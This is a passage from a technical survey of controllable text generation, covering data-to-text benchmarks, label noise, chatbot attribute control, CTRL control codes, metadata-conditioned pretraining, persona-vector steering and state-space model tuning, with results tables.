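| TR2: templates taken from the data | 15–16 | 20–21 | 66% | 73% | 0.420 |
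| Sheff2: encoder-decoder without reranking | 20–21 | 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.544 |

Sheff2 came first for naturalness and shared last place for quality. When asked to describe a coffee shop called Clowns with a rating of 3 out of 5, it wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." The sentence reads naturally, but only a judge who can see the request knows that it gets the type of venue wrong and leaves out the rating.

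Attention did not prevent such omissions. The five encoder-decoders that did not rerank their candidates by the slots they expressed took the lowest five places for quality, although two of them had modified their attention to track the slots already covered. The winner, Slug, pooled three encoder-decoders. It used a program to match words to slots and penalised candidates with unmatched slots. The same program split the training texts into single sentences, each with its own shorter slot list, which gave the networks more examples.

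Omissions were more common than additions. According to the program, 16% of TGen's outputs only left something out, 3% only added something, and 2% did both. The crowdworkers also found more omissions than additions for most systems, though their counts are less reliable because nobody checked their answers.

Handwritten templates took little effort to build and did well. The template system TUDA made no errors that the program could detect and ranked near the top for quality, though its output was the most repetitive. It would have ranked well below TGen on BLEU. None of the five word-overlap scores in the challenge had a correlation above 0.2 with the judges' rankings.

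The template system FORGE3 left out part of the input in 55% of its outputs, which makes the omissions look less like a weakness of neural networks. FORGE3 filled templates taken from the training texts, so it could not overlook a slot as a network can. It probably omitted information because the human-written texts behind its templates did too.

### How much of the error was in the labels

The organisers compared 50 slot lists with their descriptions by hand. The worker had left something out in 11 pairs and added something in 9. A sample of the same size from Wen and colleagues' restaurant data had only three mismatched pairs. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) gives an example in which the list specified a cheap pub with English food and the worker described "delicious Tuscan Beef for the cheap price of £10.50". A network trained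 on this pair learns to associate "English" with Tuscan beef. The organisers had collected about eight descriptions per list in the hope that such errors would average out.

In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) tested how much damage the errors did. They kept the human texts and corrected the slot lists to match. A program searched each text for phrases that express a slot and rebuilt the list from what it found. One list gave a price for the coffee shop Cotto and put it in the riverside area, but the worker wrote that it was in the city centre and left out the price. The program changed the area to city centre and deleted the price. By its count, 17.7% of the slots in the training data had been wrong.

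They then trained the same networks on the original and the corrected data. The table gives slot error rates, which count missing, added and wrong values, on the challenge's test lists.

| Training data | TGen without reranking | TGen with reranking | SC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% | 31.51% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% | not tested |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% | not tested |
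| Both corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% | 29.37% |

Correcting the labels removed 94% of the plain encoder-decoder's errors, so most of those errors came from the labels. Reranking on the original data removed 73%. With about seven slots per test list, correcting the labels reduced the plain network's errors from roughly one per description to one in every 15 descriptions.

This estimate is a little generous for two reasons. Correction also raised the number of distinct slot lists in training from 4,862 to 8,362, so the network saw more varied combinations. And when the researchers tested on corrected lists, which are also more varied, the error rate fell by 83% (from 10.31% to 1.72%) instead of 94%. However, about a fifth of a sample of 200 corrected labels still contained some error.

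The same program corrected the labels and scored the outputs, which would normally make the result circular, but the researchers checked 400 outputs by hand and found only two scoring mistakes. In samples of 100 outputs from TGen with reranking, they counted 22 missing slots after training on the original data and none after training on the corrected data. Slight fluency flaws fell from 14 to 5.

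It is less clear why the networks mostly omitted information, even though the workers had omitted and added it about equally often. Dušek and colleagues point to the longer test lists, many of which contained all eight slots. Another likely reason is that omissions resemble one another more than additions do. Hundreds of workers may leave out the word "restaurant", but few will invent the same beef dish, so omissions give the network a more consistent pattern to learn.

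The SC-LSTM hardly improved. The researchers suspect that it needs more values replaced with placeholders than this data allows, since people word an area such as "riverside" in several ways. The ZHAW2 entry in the challenge also used SC-LSTM units and trained on the uncorrected data, yet 76% of its outputs were fully correct according to the pattern-matching program. The error rate of about 30% is therefore probably due more to this set-up than to the gate.

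To rerank candidates, a system must detect which slots each one expresses. TGen used a trained classifier, and replacing it with the researchers' own pattern-matching program cut the error rate on the original data from 4.27% to 1.80%. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) instead tracks slot mentions during generation and uses the errors it infers to choose among the finished candidates.

### Reports on basketball games

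*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) tested generators on writing summaries of American basketball games. Unlike a restaurant generator, which has to express everything on a short list, a game-summary generator has to choose from hundreds of statistics and report them over several paragraphs without mixing them up. The paper used 4,900 professional summaries, averaging 337 words, each paired with a table of 628 entries about teams and players.

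Their networks were LSTM encoder-decoders with attention and a copying mechanism, which lets the decoder take a number straight from the table. In the best version, the probability of the next word is

$$p(y_t) = p_{\text{copy}}\; p(y_t \mid \text{table}) + (1 - p_{\text{copy}})\; p(y_t \mid \text{vocabulary})$$

At each step the network estimates $p_{\text{copy}}$, the probability that the next word comes from the table. If it does, the network chooses only among the table entries. A weaker version chose from the table entries and all ordinary words together.

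To count errors automatically, the researchers trained a separate program to extract facts from a text, such as how many points a player scored, and looked each one up in the table. They compared the networks with a simple template system that wrote an opening sentence with the score, one sentence for each of the six top scorers, and a closing sentence.

| | Templates | Best network |
|---|---|---|
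| Extracted facts per summary | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Facts that match the table | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| BLEU | 6.8 | 14.5 |

More than a quarter of the facts in the network's summaries did not match the table, though its BLEU score was twice that of the templates. The extraction program also makes mistakes, and only 92% of the facts it extracted from human summaries matched. It favours the templates by missing some of their errors, such as a closing sentence that named the same next opponents after every game.

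A published summary of a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets has most of the typical errors. The network gave both teams the same win-loss record and wrote that the Rockets "were able to out-rebound the Rockets". After reporting that the Rockets had lost in Salt Lake City, it wrote that they had won "in front of their home crowd". Sports reports often mention a winning team's home crowd, so the phrase is probable as language, and the network gave that probability more weight than the input.

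The human-written summaries used as labels are also part of the problem. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) reports that about 40% of their content does not correspond to any entry in the table. Reporters write about injuries, earlier games and the mood of a team, and a network trained on their work learns to write such things without a source. Wiseman and colleagues also tried a larger collection of summaries by fans, who often digress from the statistics, but set it aside because every network did so badly on it.

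### Conditional training and weighted decoding

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways to control four attributes of a chatbot's conversation, including how much it repeats itself and how many questions it asks. The chatbot was an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention, trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people with assigned profiles.

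In conditional training, the model receives the control input during training, as most generators in the previous years had. A program measures an attribute of every training reply, such as how rare its words are, and sorts the replies into ten groups by this measure. The decoder receives the embedding of the reply's group at every word. A user then picks a group before the conversation starts.

See and colleagues wanted to set the rate of questions for a whole conversation and let the network choose when to produce them. They divided replies into 11 groups, each with a different proportion of questions. In group 7, for example, 70% of the replies contained a question mark. The group label does not determine whether a particular reply is a question, so the network has to use the conversation to decide.

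Weighted decoding leaves the trained network alone and changes the word scores as it writes:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{text so far}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f_i(w)$$

Each feature $f_i$ measures some property of a candidate word $w$, such as its rarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user sets its weight $\lambda_i$. If two candidates have rarities of 0.5 and 0.1, a weight of 4 multiplies the odds of the rarer word against the more common one by $e^{4 \times 0.4} \approx 5$. A weight of 10 multiplies them by about 55, which is enough to override most of what the network has learned about which word fits.

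| Attribute | Conditional training | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Failed | Worked well |
| Specificity (rare words) | Worked within a narrow range | Worked over a wide range, with nonsense at the extremes |
| Relatedness to the partner's message | Almost no effect | Worked, with nonsense at high weights |
| Asking questions | Worked well | Worked in part, with side effects |

Conditional training could not control repetition. People rarely repeat themselves, so the data had too few repetitive replies for the network to learn what the label meant. Weighted decoding does not need such examples. Penalizing any word that would complete a word pair from the chatbot's earlier replies, and banning repeated content words, cut the share of repeated pairs from 46.9% to 0.7%, compared with 4.7% in human conversations.

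For questions, conditional training worked better than weighted decoding. It could set the share of replies with a question mark anywhere from 1.4% to 97.7%. Weighted decoding can only favour or penalise single words, so it used a list of question words and the question mark. A positive weight could produce "Who? When? How?", and a negative one discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit" because they contained a listed word.

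The two methods also interfered with each other. When repeated word pairs were penalized, the highest question setting produced questions in only 79.7% of replies, because most questions need pairs such as "do you" and "what is". The rate rose to 99.5% when the researchers used this penalty only to choose among finished replies.

Both methods could control specificity, but they failed differently. When told "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment", the uncontrolled chatbot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" Conditional training at a high setting gave "That sounds like a rewarding career!" Weighted decoding at a weight of 7 gave "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Conditional training is safer because the network has learned to produce replies that match the label and make sense, while weighted decoding can force an attribute into the text whether or not it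 fits.

### What people thought of the controlled chatbots

More than 100 crowdworkers tested each of 28 versions of the chatbot. Each worker chatted for six turns and then answered questions about the conversation. Scores run from 1 to 4, except the score for avoiding repetition, which runs from 1 to 3.

| Version | Engaging | Avoids repetition | Makes sense | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
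| No control | 2.35 | 2.14 | 3.40 | 1.81 |
| Less repetition | 2.89 | 2.89 | 3.68 | 2.50 |
| Less repetition, rarer words | 2.99 | 2.95 | 3.63 | 2.49 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 3.07 | 2.88 | 3.53 | 2.42 |
| Human partner | 3.31 | 2.90 | 3.84 | 3.40 |

Most of the improvement came from controlling repetition. The engagement score rose by another 0.18 when the chatbot asked questions in about 66% of replies. But individual ratings varied by about 0.9 points and each version had only about 100 raters, so that gain could be due to chance. The best version scored 3.1, matching the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which had trained on about 12 times as much data.

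A setting can also work as intended without improving human ratings. Raising the weight for relatedness to 5 made replies much more similar to the partner's messages, but the workers rated the chatbot as a slightly worse listener (3.27 against 3.37) and thought it made less sense (3.49 against 3.73). The researchers had expected the opposite after judging 100 examples themselves. They suspect that odd wording bothered the workers more than it bothered them, and that bland but unrelated replies bothered the workers less.

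The results also depended on how people judged the conversations. Rarer words barely changed the ratings for how interesting a conversation was. But when other workers compared two conversations side by side, they found weighted decoding with a weight of 4 more interesting than repetition control alone 75.5% of the time. They favored conditional training at a similar level of rarity 56.2% of the time.

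### Rewarding replies that match the label

Weighted decoding bypasses the training loss by intervening after training. Kawano, Yoshino and Nakamura (2019) instead changed the training itself in *Neural Conversation Model Controllable by Given Dialogue Act Based on Adversarial Learning*. They argue that a generator can drift towards the most common kind of reply because cross-entropy doesn't measure whether a whole reply fits its label. Their labels gave only the type of dialogue act, without slots. In a collection of 13,118 everyday conversations, 46,532 turns gave information, 29,428 asked questions, 17,295 were directives such as requests, and 9,724 made commitments.

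The method trains two recurrent networks against each other. The generator writes a reply for a requested type of act. The discriminator sorts replies into five classes, one for each of the four types of act in human replies and one for machine-written replies. The generator's reward is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the requested type, so its replies must look both human and of the right type. Only complete replies receive a reward, so the method estimates the value of each word by finishing the reply five times from that point and averaging the rewards.

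A separate classifier found the requested type in 87.0% of replies from an ordinary conditional generator and in 89.5% after adversarial training. For directives, a score that combines precision and recall rose from 0.72 to 0.81. Even before adversarial training, the generator wrote questions almost every time they were requested.

The form of the reward determined whether control improved. In another version, the discriminator received the label but only had to distinguish human replies from generated ones, and control got slightly worse (86.2%).

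A trained annotator judged that 74.3% of the ordinary generator's replies and 79.7% of the new method's had the right type of act. The difference is uncertain because it comes from one annotator and a sample of about 120 replies. Judges also found 42% of the new method's replies unusable, compared with 51% of the ordinary generator's. Perplexity rose from 36.7 to 39.7, as expected when a network is no longer trained only to predict human replies. The ordinary generator evidently used its labels even though it was trained with cross-entropy, and replacing cross-entropy brought a modest gain.

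### Style when the facts must be right

Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021) combined control of facts and style in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*. In schema-guided generation, the input describes each slot in ordinary words, such as "city where the restaurant is located", which gives the generator more information than the slot name alone. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer GPT-2 on 118,715 examples and compared conditional training with weighted decoding. Their weighted decoding uses a classifier to estimate how well each candidate word suits the style, then multiplies this estimate by the word's ordinary probability.

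Conditional training easily controlled styles that depend on particular words or on length. It produced a first-person pronoun on request in 99.9% of outputs and a short sentence in 96.4%. But it produced a "descriptive" sentence, one with more than two adjectives, in only 19.6%. About 95% of the training sentences had fewer than two adjectives, so the network had few descriptive examples to learn from. See and colleagues had found a similar problem with repetition.

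For broader styles, weighted decoding got better classifier scores in three cases out of four. Human judges, who rated three of the styles on a scale of 1 to 5, saw hardly any difference.

| Requested style | Classifier: conditional training | Classifier: weighted decoding | Judges: conditional training | Judges: weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 70.0% | 42.5% | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Negative | 7.5% | 25.0% | 2.78 | 2.86 |
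| Positive | 17.5% | 65.0% | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| Empathetic | 21.5% | 31.0% | not tested | not tested |

The same classifier steered the weighted decoding and scored the outputs, so using its scores as evidence is circular. The gap of nearly 50 points in its scores for positive style disappeared when people judged the outputs. They still rated weighted decoding as more fluent for every style they judged, with 4.30 against 3.83 for formal sentences.

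By automatic count, about 1% of slots had errors with conditional training and 2% with weighted decoding. Human judges found a missing slot value in 15% to 28% of outputs and invented content in 13% to 30%. Part of the gap arises because the judges' figures are per output rather than per slot. The automatic count also covers only slots with explicit values, so it misses invented details, such as saying a restaurant "serves curry" when the request gave only its name and city. GPT-2 added that phrase without any style request, and when asked for a longer sentence about the same restaurant, it described the dishes as Taiwanese.

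### Why generators ignore a control input

A control input may have little effect for two main reasons. It may add little to what the network can already predict, or its labels may be wrong, so the network correctly learns not to rely on them.

A small calculation shows how the second problem leads to the first. Suppose half the restaurants in a dataset are cheap and half are expensive, and that people use the word "cheap" for 90% of the cheap ones and 10% of the others. Switching the price slot from expensive to cheap then multiplies the odds of the word by 81. Now let one price label in five be wrong. Among texts labelled cheap, the word appears in only

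$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of cases, and among texts labelled expensive it appears in 26%. A network that learns these rates perfectly will multiply the odds by about 8 instead of 81. The label's value for predicting the word also falls, from 0.53 bits to 0.17. From the loss alone, nobody could tell this network from one whose labels are accurate but uninformative.

Correcting the labels and retraining distinguishes between the two explanations. In the E2E experiments, this removed most of the plain encoder-decoder's errors. The chatbot's relatedness labels were already accurate for what they measured, since a formula had computed them directly from the texts, but conditional training still failed. Knowing that a reply will resemble the previous message is little help in predicting the next word until the network learns which words would create the resemblance. Training with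 accurate labels can also fail when one value is too rare, as with repetitive replies and descriptive sentences. The remedy is then more examples or a method that needs none.

### Checking facts in large language models

A large language model can be instructed in the prompt to be accurate. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) prompts the model to express all the given facts, add none, and keep every number, date and value unchanged. The question in its title also applies to the basketball network, which wrote about a home crowd because reports usually mention one.

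Since these models word facts freely, counting placeholders no longer works as a check. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a language model mark each faulty passage as contradicting the data, impossible to check against the data, misleading, or wrong in some other way. If the data do not give an actor's nationality, calling the actor Indian counts as an error even if it is true.

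Researchers still use the restaurant descriptions to test such checks. *XQDT* (2026) proposes an automatic measure of how well a text matches its data and uses the corrected E2E data in its experiments. For comparison, it prompts five language models, including GPT-5.1, to find the mismatches, and it uses human judgements from the original challenge as a reference.

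## From 2019: Control inputs in large language models

Most recurrent generators took their control input as a vector, through extra weights. The politeness token of 2016 needed no extra weights because the translation network treated it as another word in the source sentence. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to a general language model in *CTRL*. They trained a transformer with 1.63 billion weights, then the largest publicly released language model, on texts that each began with a control code, an ordinary token such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror".

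### Codes taken from the data's sources

Keskar and colleagues labeled their 140 GB of text by source instead of annotating it. Amazon reviews got the code "Reviews", out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg got "Books", and a Reddit forum for scary stories got "Horror". Some codes can be followed by a second code. "Reviews" can take a star rating, and "Links", the code for general web pages, can take the page's address.

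The researchers split the data into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source code at the start of each one, so even a passage from the middle of a novel begins with "Books". More specific codes, such as ratings, appear only where they occur in the data, often at the start of a document.

Labels of this kind take no extra work to produce, but users can request only the kinds of text that happened to have their own source. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) set out to compare its method with CTRL on seven topics, but found matching codes for only five, with none for the military or space. For positive and negative text, it had to use CTRL's "Reviews" code with a high or low rating, although the openings to be continued included "The chicken" and "The lake". A five-star rating in CTRL's data means a satisfied Amazon customer, so a user can't request a positive tone without also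 requesting a product review.

Web addresses are more flexible because users can make them up. Keskar and colleagues invented three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The 2007 address gave a date in September, when Gordon Brown had already replaced Blair. Given an invented address about a "star" being spotted, the model wrote an astronomy story when the site was CNN and described a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site.

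### How well the codes worked

The evidence for control consists of sample outputs. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a terrified victim and a spider under "Horror", and about a sharp tool that "does the job well" under "Reviews". Given "My neighbor is", it wrote a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and described a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal". The model could also combine codes. When the researchers mixed the diet forum's code with the format of the translation data, it produced English sentences about losing weight with German translations.

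Keskar and colleagues did not count how often the text matched its code or have human judges rate it. To generate the samples, they divided the scores of tokens already used by about 1.2 to prevent repetition, then took the most probable token at each step. This is a form of weighted decoding. It lowers a score of 6 to 5, for example, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of 2.7. Because the program always took the most probable token, the samples show roughly the most typical text for each source according to the model, rather than how reliably a random draw would fit.

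The model can also run in reverse to find the likely source of a text, like the beer-review network of Lipton and colleagues. Keskar and colleagues treated all sources as equally common, because using each source's actual share of the data favoured the large ones too heavily. Suppose a sentence is 7 times as probable under the fitness forum's code as under the news code, but the data contain 20 times as much news as forum text. With the actual shares, news would be rated almost three times as likely as the forum to be the source.

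When all sources were weighted equally, the model traced the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to Project Gutenberg. For a sentence that called carbohydrates the enemy of getting lean, it picked three forums on fitness and dieting. Tiny changes to the text could alter the ranking. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. The researchers warn that the method detects where similar language occurs and does not show whether a statement is true. They give no accuracy figures.

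### Why one mention is enough

Lipton and colleagues had joined the control input to every character because a recurrent network would otherwise have forgotten it. A transformer does not need the repetition. To predict the next token, each of its attention heads computes a query vector $q_t$ from the current position and a key vector $k_j$ from every position so far, and gives position $j$ the weight

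$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is a constant tied to the size of the vectors. The head then averages information from all positions using these weights. Nothing in the formula makes a weight shrink with distance. A code at the first position is one step away from the thousandth token, just as it is from the second.

The control code competes with more tokens as the text grows. If its score $q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 60% of the attention weight among 100 other tokens and 13% among 1,000. Attention therefore dilutes an early instruction without erasing it, which is consistent with the gradual persona drift in long conversations.

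An attention head's query changes with each token, so the head can also give the control code a large weight at one word and almost none at the next. Tang and colleagues had added a gate to their review generator for this purpose. A transformer can also attend to its own output, so it can in principle track which facts it has already expressed. Wen and colleagues' generator needed a gate for this, which cleared each slot once the text had expressed it.

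### From codes to prompts

A prompt is the control input $c$ in the formula for conditional language models, where $c$ is the text that comes before the reply. A chatbot's system prompt, the instructions its developer places before the conversation, occupies the same position as "Horror" does in CTRL.

Unlike a control code, a prompt need not have been a label in the training data. The CTRL code "Horror" works because thousands of training texts began with it. Nobody has a collection of texts labelled "a polite refusal in the form of a ship's log", but a large model has learned from other texts what each of those words implies and can combine them. CTRL's invented web addresses were a small step in this direction, since they recombined familiar parts such as a site, a year and a subject.

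The second difference is in the training. A model trained only to predict text uses a request as evidence about what kind of document it is in. "Write a polite letter to a customer" might come from a textbook, in which case the most likely continuation is the next exercise. Developers therefore train the model further on requests paired with suitable replies, a step called instruction tuning. This is conditional training with whole sentences in place of labels. As with other conditional training, the effect can fade once the training data no longer reward it. Scholz and colleagues found this with formality.

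### Web addresses as training labels

CTRL's method has returned in pretraining, the long first stage in which a large language model learns to predict text, now mostly to speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* kept the web address before each document for the first 90% of training. The loss covered only the document, so the model was not trained to predict addresses.

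The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion weights. The scores below are averages over ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with no address in the prompt.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no addresses | 55.7% |
| 240 billion tokens, no addresses | 56.7% |
| 160 billion tokens, addresses throughout | 50.3% |
| 160 billion tokens, addresses in a random 90% of documents | 56.4% |
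| 160 billion tokens, addresses for the first 90% of training | 56.7% |

Training with the addresses thus took a third less data. The method also helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and it helped on three collections of web text. Because training is expensive, each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The drop to 50.3% is large enough to trust, and it shows that a model always trained with the label does much worse without it.

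Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7%. Evidently, the labels only need to show which pages belong together, not that a page comes from an encyclopedia. Labels that grouped pages too broadly, such as "org", brought half the gain (56.2%). In *Beyond URLs*, a model trained on 60 billion tokens with fine-grained labels in front of the text matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Some labels also helped at the end of the text, where 80 billion tokens were enough to match it. A label at the end cannot guide the prediction of the words before it, so in that case the gain must come from learning to predict the label.

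The meaning of an address matters for steering, since no user could make up a suitable random string. The researchers wrote an imaginary address for each of the ten tests, such as one for a fact-quiz site for science questions. This raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses and from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary one. The effect was greater when the prompt contained no worked examples. On one common-sense test, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a real trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

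They also generated 4,096 texts from each model and used a classifier to rate their toxicity. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the texts from both models less toxic, and the reduction was larger for the model trained with addresses. The ordinary model had presumably seen web addresses within its training texts, so the address worked to some extent as a prompt.

At least one released large model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained this way. Each training text was preceded by a readable line giving its content type, language, subject area and source. At first the model learned to predict this line along with the text. Later the line was removed from the loss, on the assumption that the model had learned to use it.

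### When labels in training do harm

The next experiment explains why training with labels might make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* uses text generated entirely from artificial grammars. Each grammar builds a sequence in five stages, with one of two sets of rules at each stage, so there are 32 possible grammars. Five labels identify these choices. The researchers trained small transformers with zero, one, three or all five labels in front of half the sequences, and hid the labels in the other half.

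They then gave each model the first few tokens of a new sequence, without labels, and checked whether its continuation obeyed the rules.

| Labels given in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

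Given five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Given 25 tokens, every model trained with labels did at least slightly better than the one trained without them. These differences did not appear in the ordinary training loss, which, without labels in the prompt, was practically the same for all four models at every position the researchers checked.

Their explanation splits the prediction of a continuation $y$ from a prompt $x$ into two parts:

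$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\; p(j \mid x)$$

The model has to infer which labels $j$ the prompt suggests and then continue the text as those labels require. Training with labels makes the continuation easier to learn but gives the model less practice at inferring the labels, because they are supplied half the time. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the labels from the models' internal values. After five tokens, the classifiers performed at chance on the models trained with three or five labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, they did nearly as well on those models as on the model trained without labels.

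"The patient" could open a medical record or a novel. A model that has usually been told the type of document will be poor at guessing it from two words, but once a whole paragraph has made the type clear, it may write a better medical record than a model that was not told. This may also help explain the results of the experiments with web addresses. Their ten-test average used long prompts, with five worked examples each, and the results from artificial grammars would lead us to expect a gain on long prompts.

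### Vectors for character traits

While control inputs were increasingly written as text, other researchers went back to adding vectors. In 2017, Radford and colleagues had held a single sentiment unit in an LSTM at a fixed value. The newer methods, known as activation steering, shift thousands of a model's internal values at once along a chosen direction.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, built on a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues called persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as humour, the method uses five system prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its absence. The model answers 20 questions under each, which makes 200 replies. A program records the model's hidden state at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of each reply, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's:

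$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}$$

During generation, the program adds this vector to the hidden state at every token of the reply, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the trait.

Like the speaker embedding that Li and colleagues gave their decoder in 2016, the result adds the same bias at every word. The two differ in how the vector is produced and in what the rest of the network has learned to do with it.

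| | Speaker embedding | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training adjusts random numbers until they help predict one person's replies | Subtraction of average hidden states under opposite instructions |
| Text needed | At least 60 exchanges by each person | 200 replies that the model writes itself |
| Meaning | Unknown, a mixture of whatever sets the person apart | One trait, named in advance |
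| Entry point | The gates and memory cell of the decoder | The hidden state after one layer |
| Rest of the network | Learns together with the vector | Stays as it was |
| Strength | Set by training | Chosen by the user |
| Quality | Perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2 | Coherence falls as the strength rises |

The last row probably follows from the two above it. Li and colleagues trained their decoder with every speaker's vector, so none of those vectors was new to it. A model that receives a persona vector has never trained with one, and a large $\alpha$ can produce hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

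Izawa and colleagues measured how amplifying or suppressing a trait affected coherence in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They tested six traits: evil, sycophancy, making up information, humour, passion and chronic helplessness. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Both amplifying and suppressing a trait reduced coherence, but amplifying it did so sooner and more steeply. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed. For every trait except making up information, they stayed within half a percent, even at strengths where the generated text was incoherent.

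Some traits are harder to induce than others while keeping the text coherent. *Persona Dosing* (2026) reports the highest trait score that each of several methods reached with average coherence at 75 or above. On a Llama model, adding a constant vector reached 92.7 for optimism, 34.9 for humour and 4.7 for evil. Chatbots are usually optimistic already, so a small change is enough. The paper's own method, which calibrates the dose, reached 94.2, 76.6 and 43.0. On a Qwen model, however, the constant vector scored higher for inventing facts (98.7 against 88.1).

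### Where and when to add the vector

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the loss of coherence came from adding the vector at the usual point, the residual stream. This is the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, and it carries grammar, facts and everything else the model has computed. A vector extracted from it picks up unrelated material, and adding the vector amplifies that material. In each model, they found that the same three attention heads, all in one layer, contributed most to all six traits.

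They compared entry points by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more. For humour in the Qwen model, adding the vector to the residual stream at the end of a layer gave a score of 17.8, while adding it only to the three heads gave 60.7. Adding it to the heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were the harmful traits, which were easier to amplify through the residual stream just after the attention step.

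In another experiment, the researchers asked the Qwen model for a trait through its system prompt, then set the outputs of the most important heads to zero. The trait largely disappeared, while coherence and knowledge hardly changed. Prompts therefore seem to depend on some of the same parts of the network as the added vector.

Added vectors often control a model less well than a prompt does, so Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the two directly. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, ran the same reply through the model without the instruction, and took the difference between the hidden states at each token, which is the vector that the prompt in effect adds. When the instruction was to be sycophantic, this vector was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

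Their replacement computes the strength afresh at each token from the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\; v$$

Training chooses $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the new hidden states resemble those the prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when the text had to stay coherent, and compared well with prompting on two of them. The gate in Tang and colleagues' earlier review generator worked similarly.

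### The return of the recurrent state

Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which becomes expensive in long texts. This has revived interest in recurrent networks, whose state stays the same size however long the text is. Two families, Mamba and RWKV, can train about as efficiently as transformers and have performed comparably at equal size. Mamba is a state-space model, in which the state changes by a linear rule:

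$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, $y_t$ is its output, and the matrices depend on the current token. $A_t$ acts as a forget gate.

The old question of whether to supply a control input once or at every word has come back with these models. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, considered a learned prefix, a set of trainable vectors in front of the text that works well in transformers. In the simplest state-space models, where $A$ is constant, they showed that a prefix can do no more than change the starting state:

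$$\hat{h}_t = h_t + A^t h_{\text{prefix}}$$

The factor $A^t$ tends to shrink with every token, so the prefix fades. Their remedy is to learn a vector $h'$ and add $C_t h'$ to the output at every step, which has no such factor. They compared the alternatives on Mamba models whose other weights stayed fixed:

| What the training adjusts | Database queries (accuracy) | Text from data (BLEU) | Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-1) |
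|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 39.7% | 42.5 | 50.6 |
| Starting state | 51.8% | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| Offset at every step | 57.4% | 47.0 | 50.9 |

The order in the first two columns is what we would expect from Tang and colleagues' review generator. The scores for summaries hardly differ. LoRA, which adds low-rank matrices to the weights much as Jaech and Ostendorf did in 2017, scored slightly lower than the offset on database queries (56.3%) but higher on text from data (50.8). Each of these vectors adapts the model to one task, so the test doesn't show how well an offset would control style.

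A learned starting state is still attractive because it is small. If the state is a vector, it needs only one number per hidden unit in each layer. With 12 layers of 768 units, that would be 9,216 numbers, about as many as the translation decoder of Sutskever and colleagues received from its encoder in 2014. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025) uses a learned starting state to adapt a music model to a style. *State Tuning* (2025) uses the same approach to adapt the language model RWKV-7 without changing its weights. *DREAMSTATE* (2026) proposes generating suitable states with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

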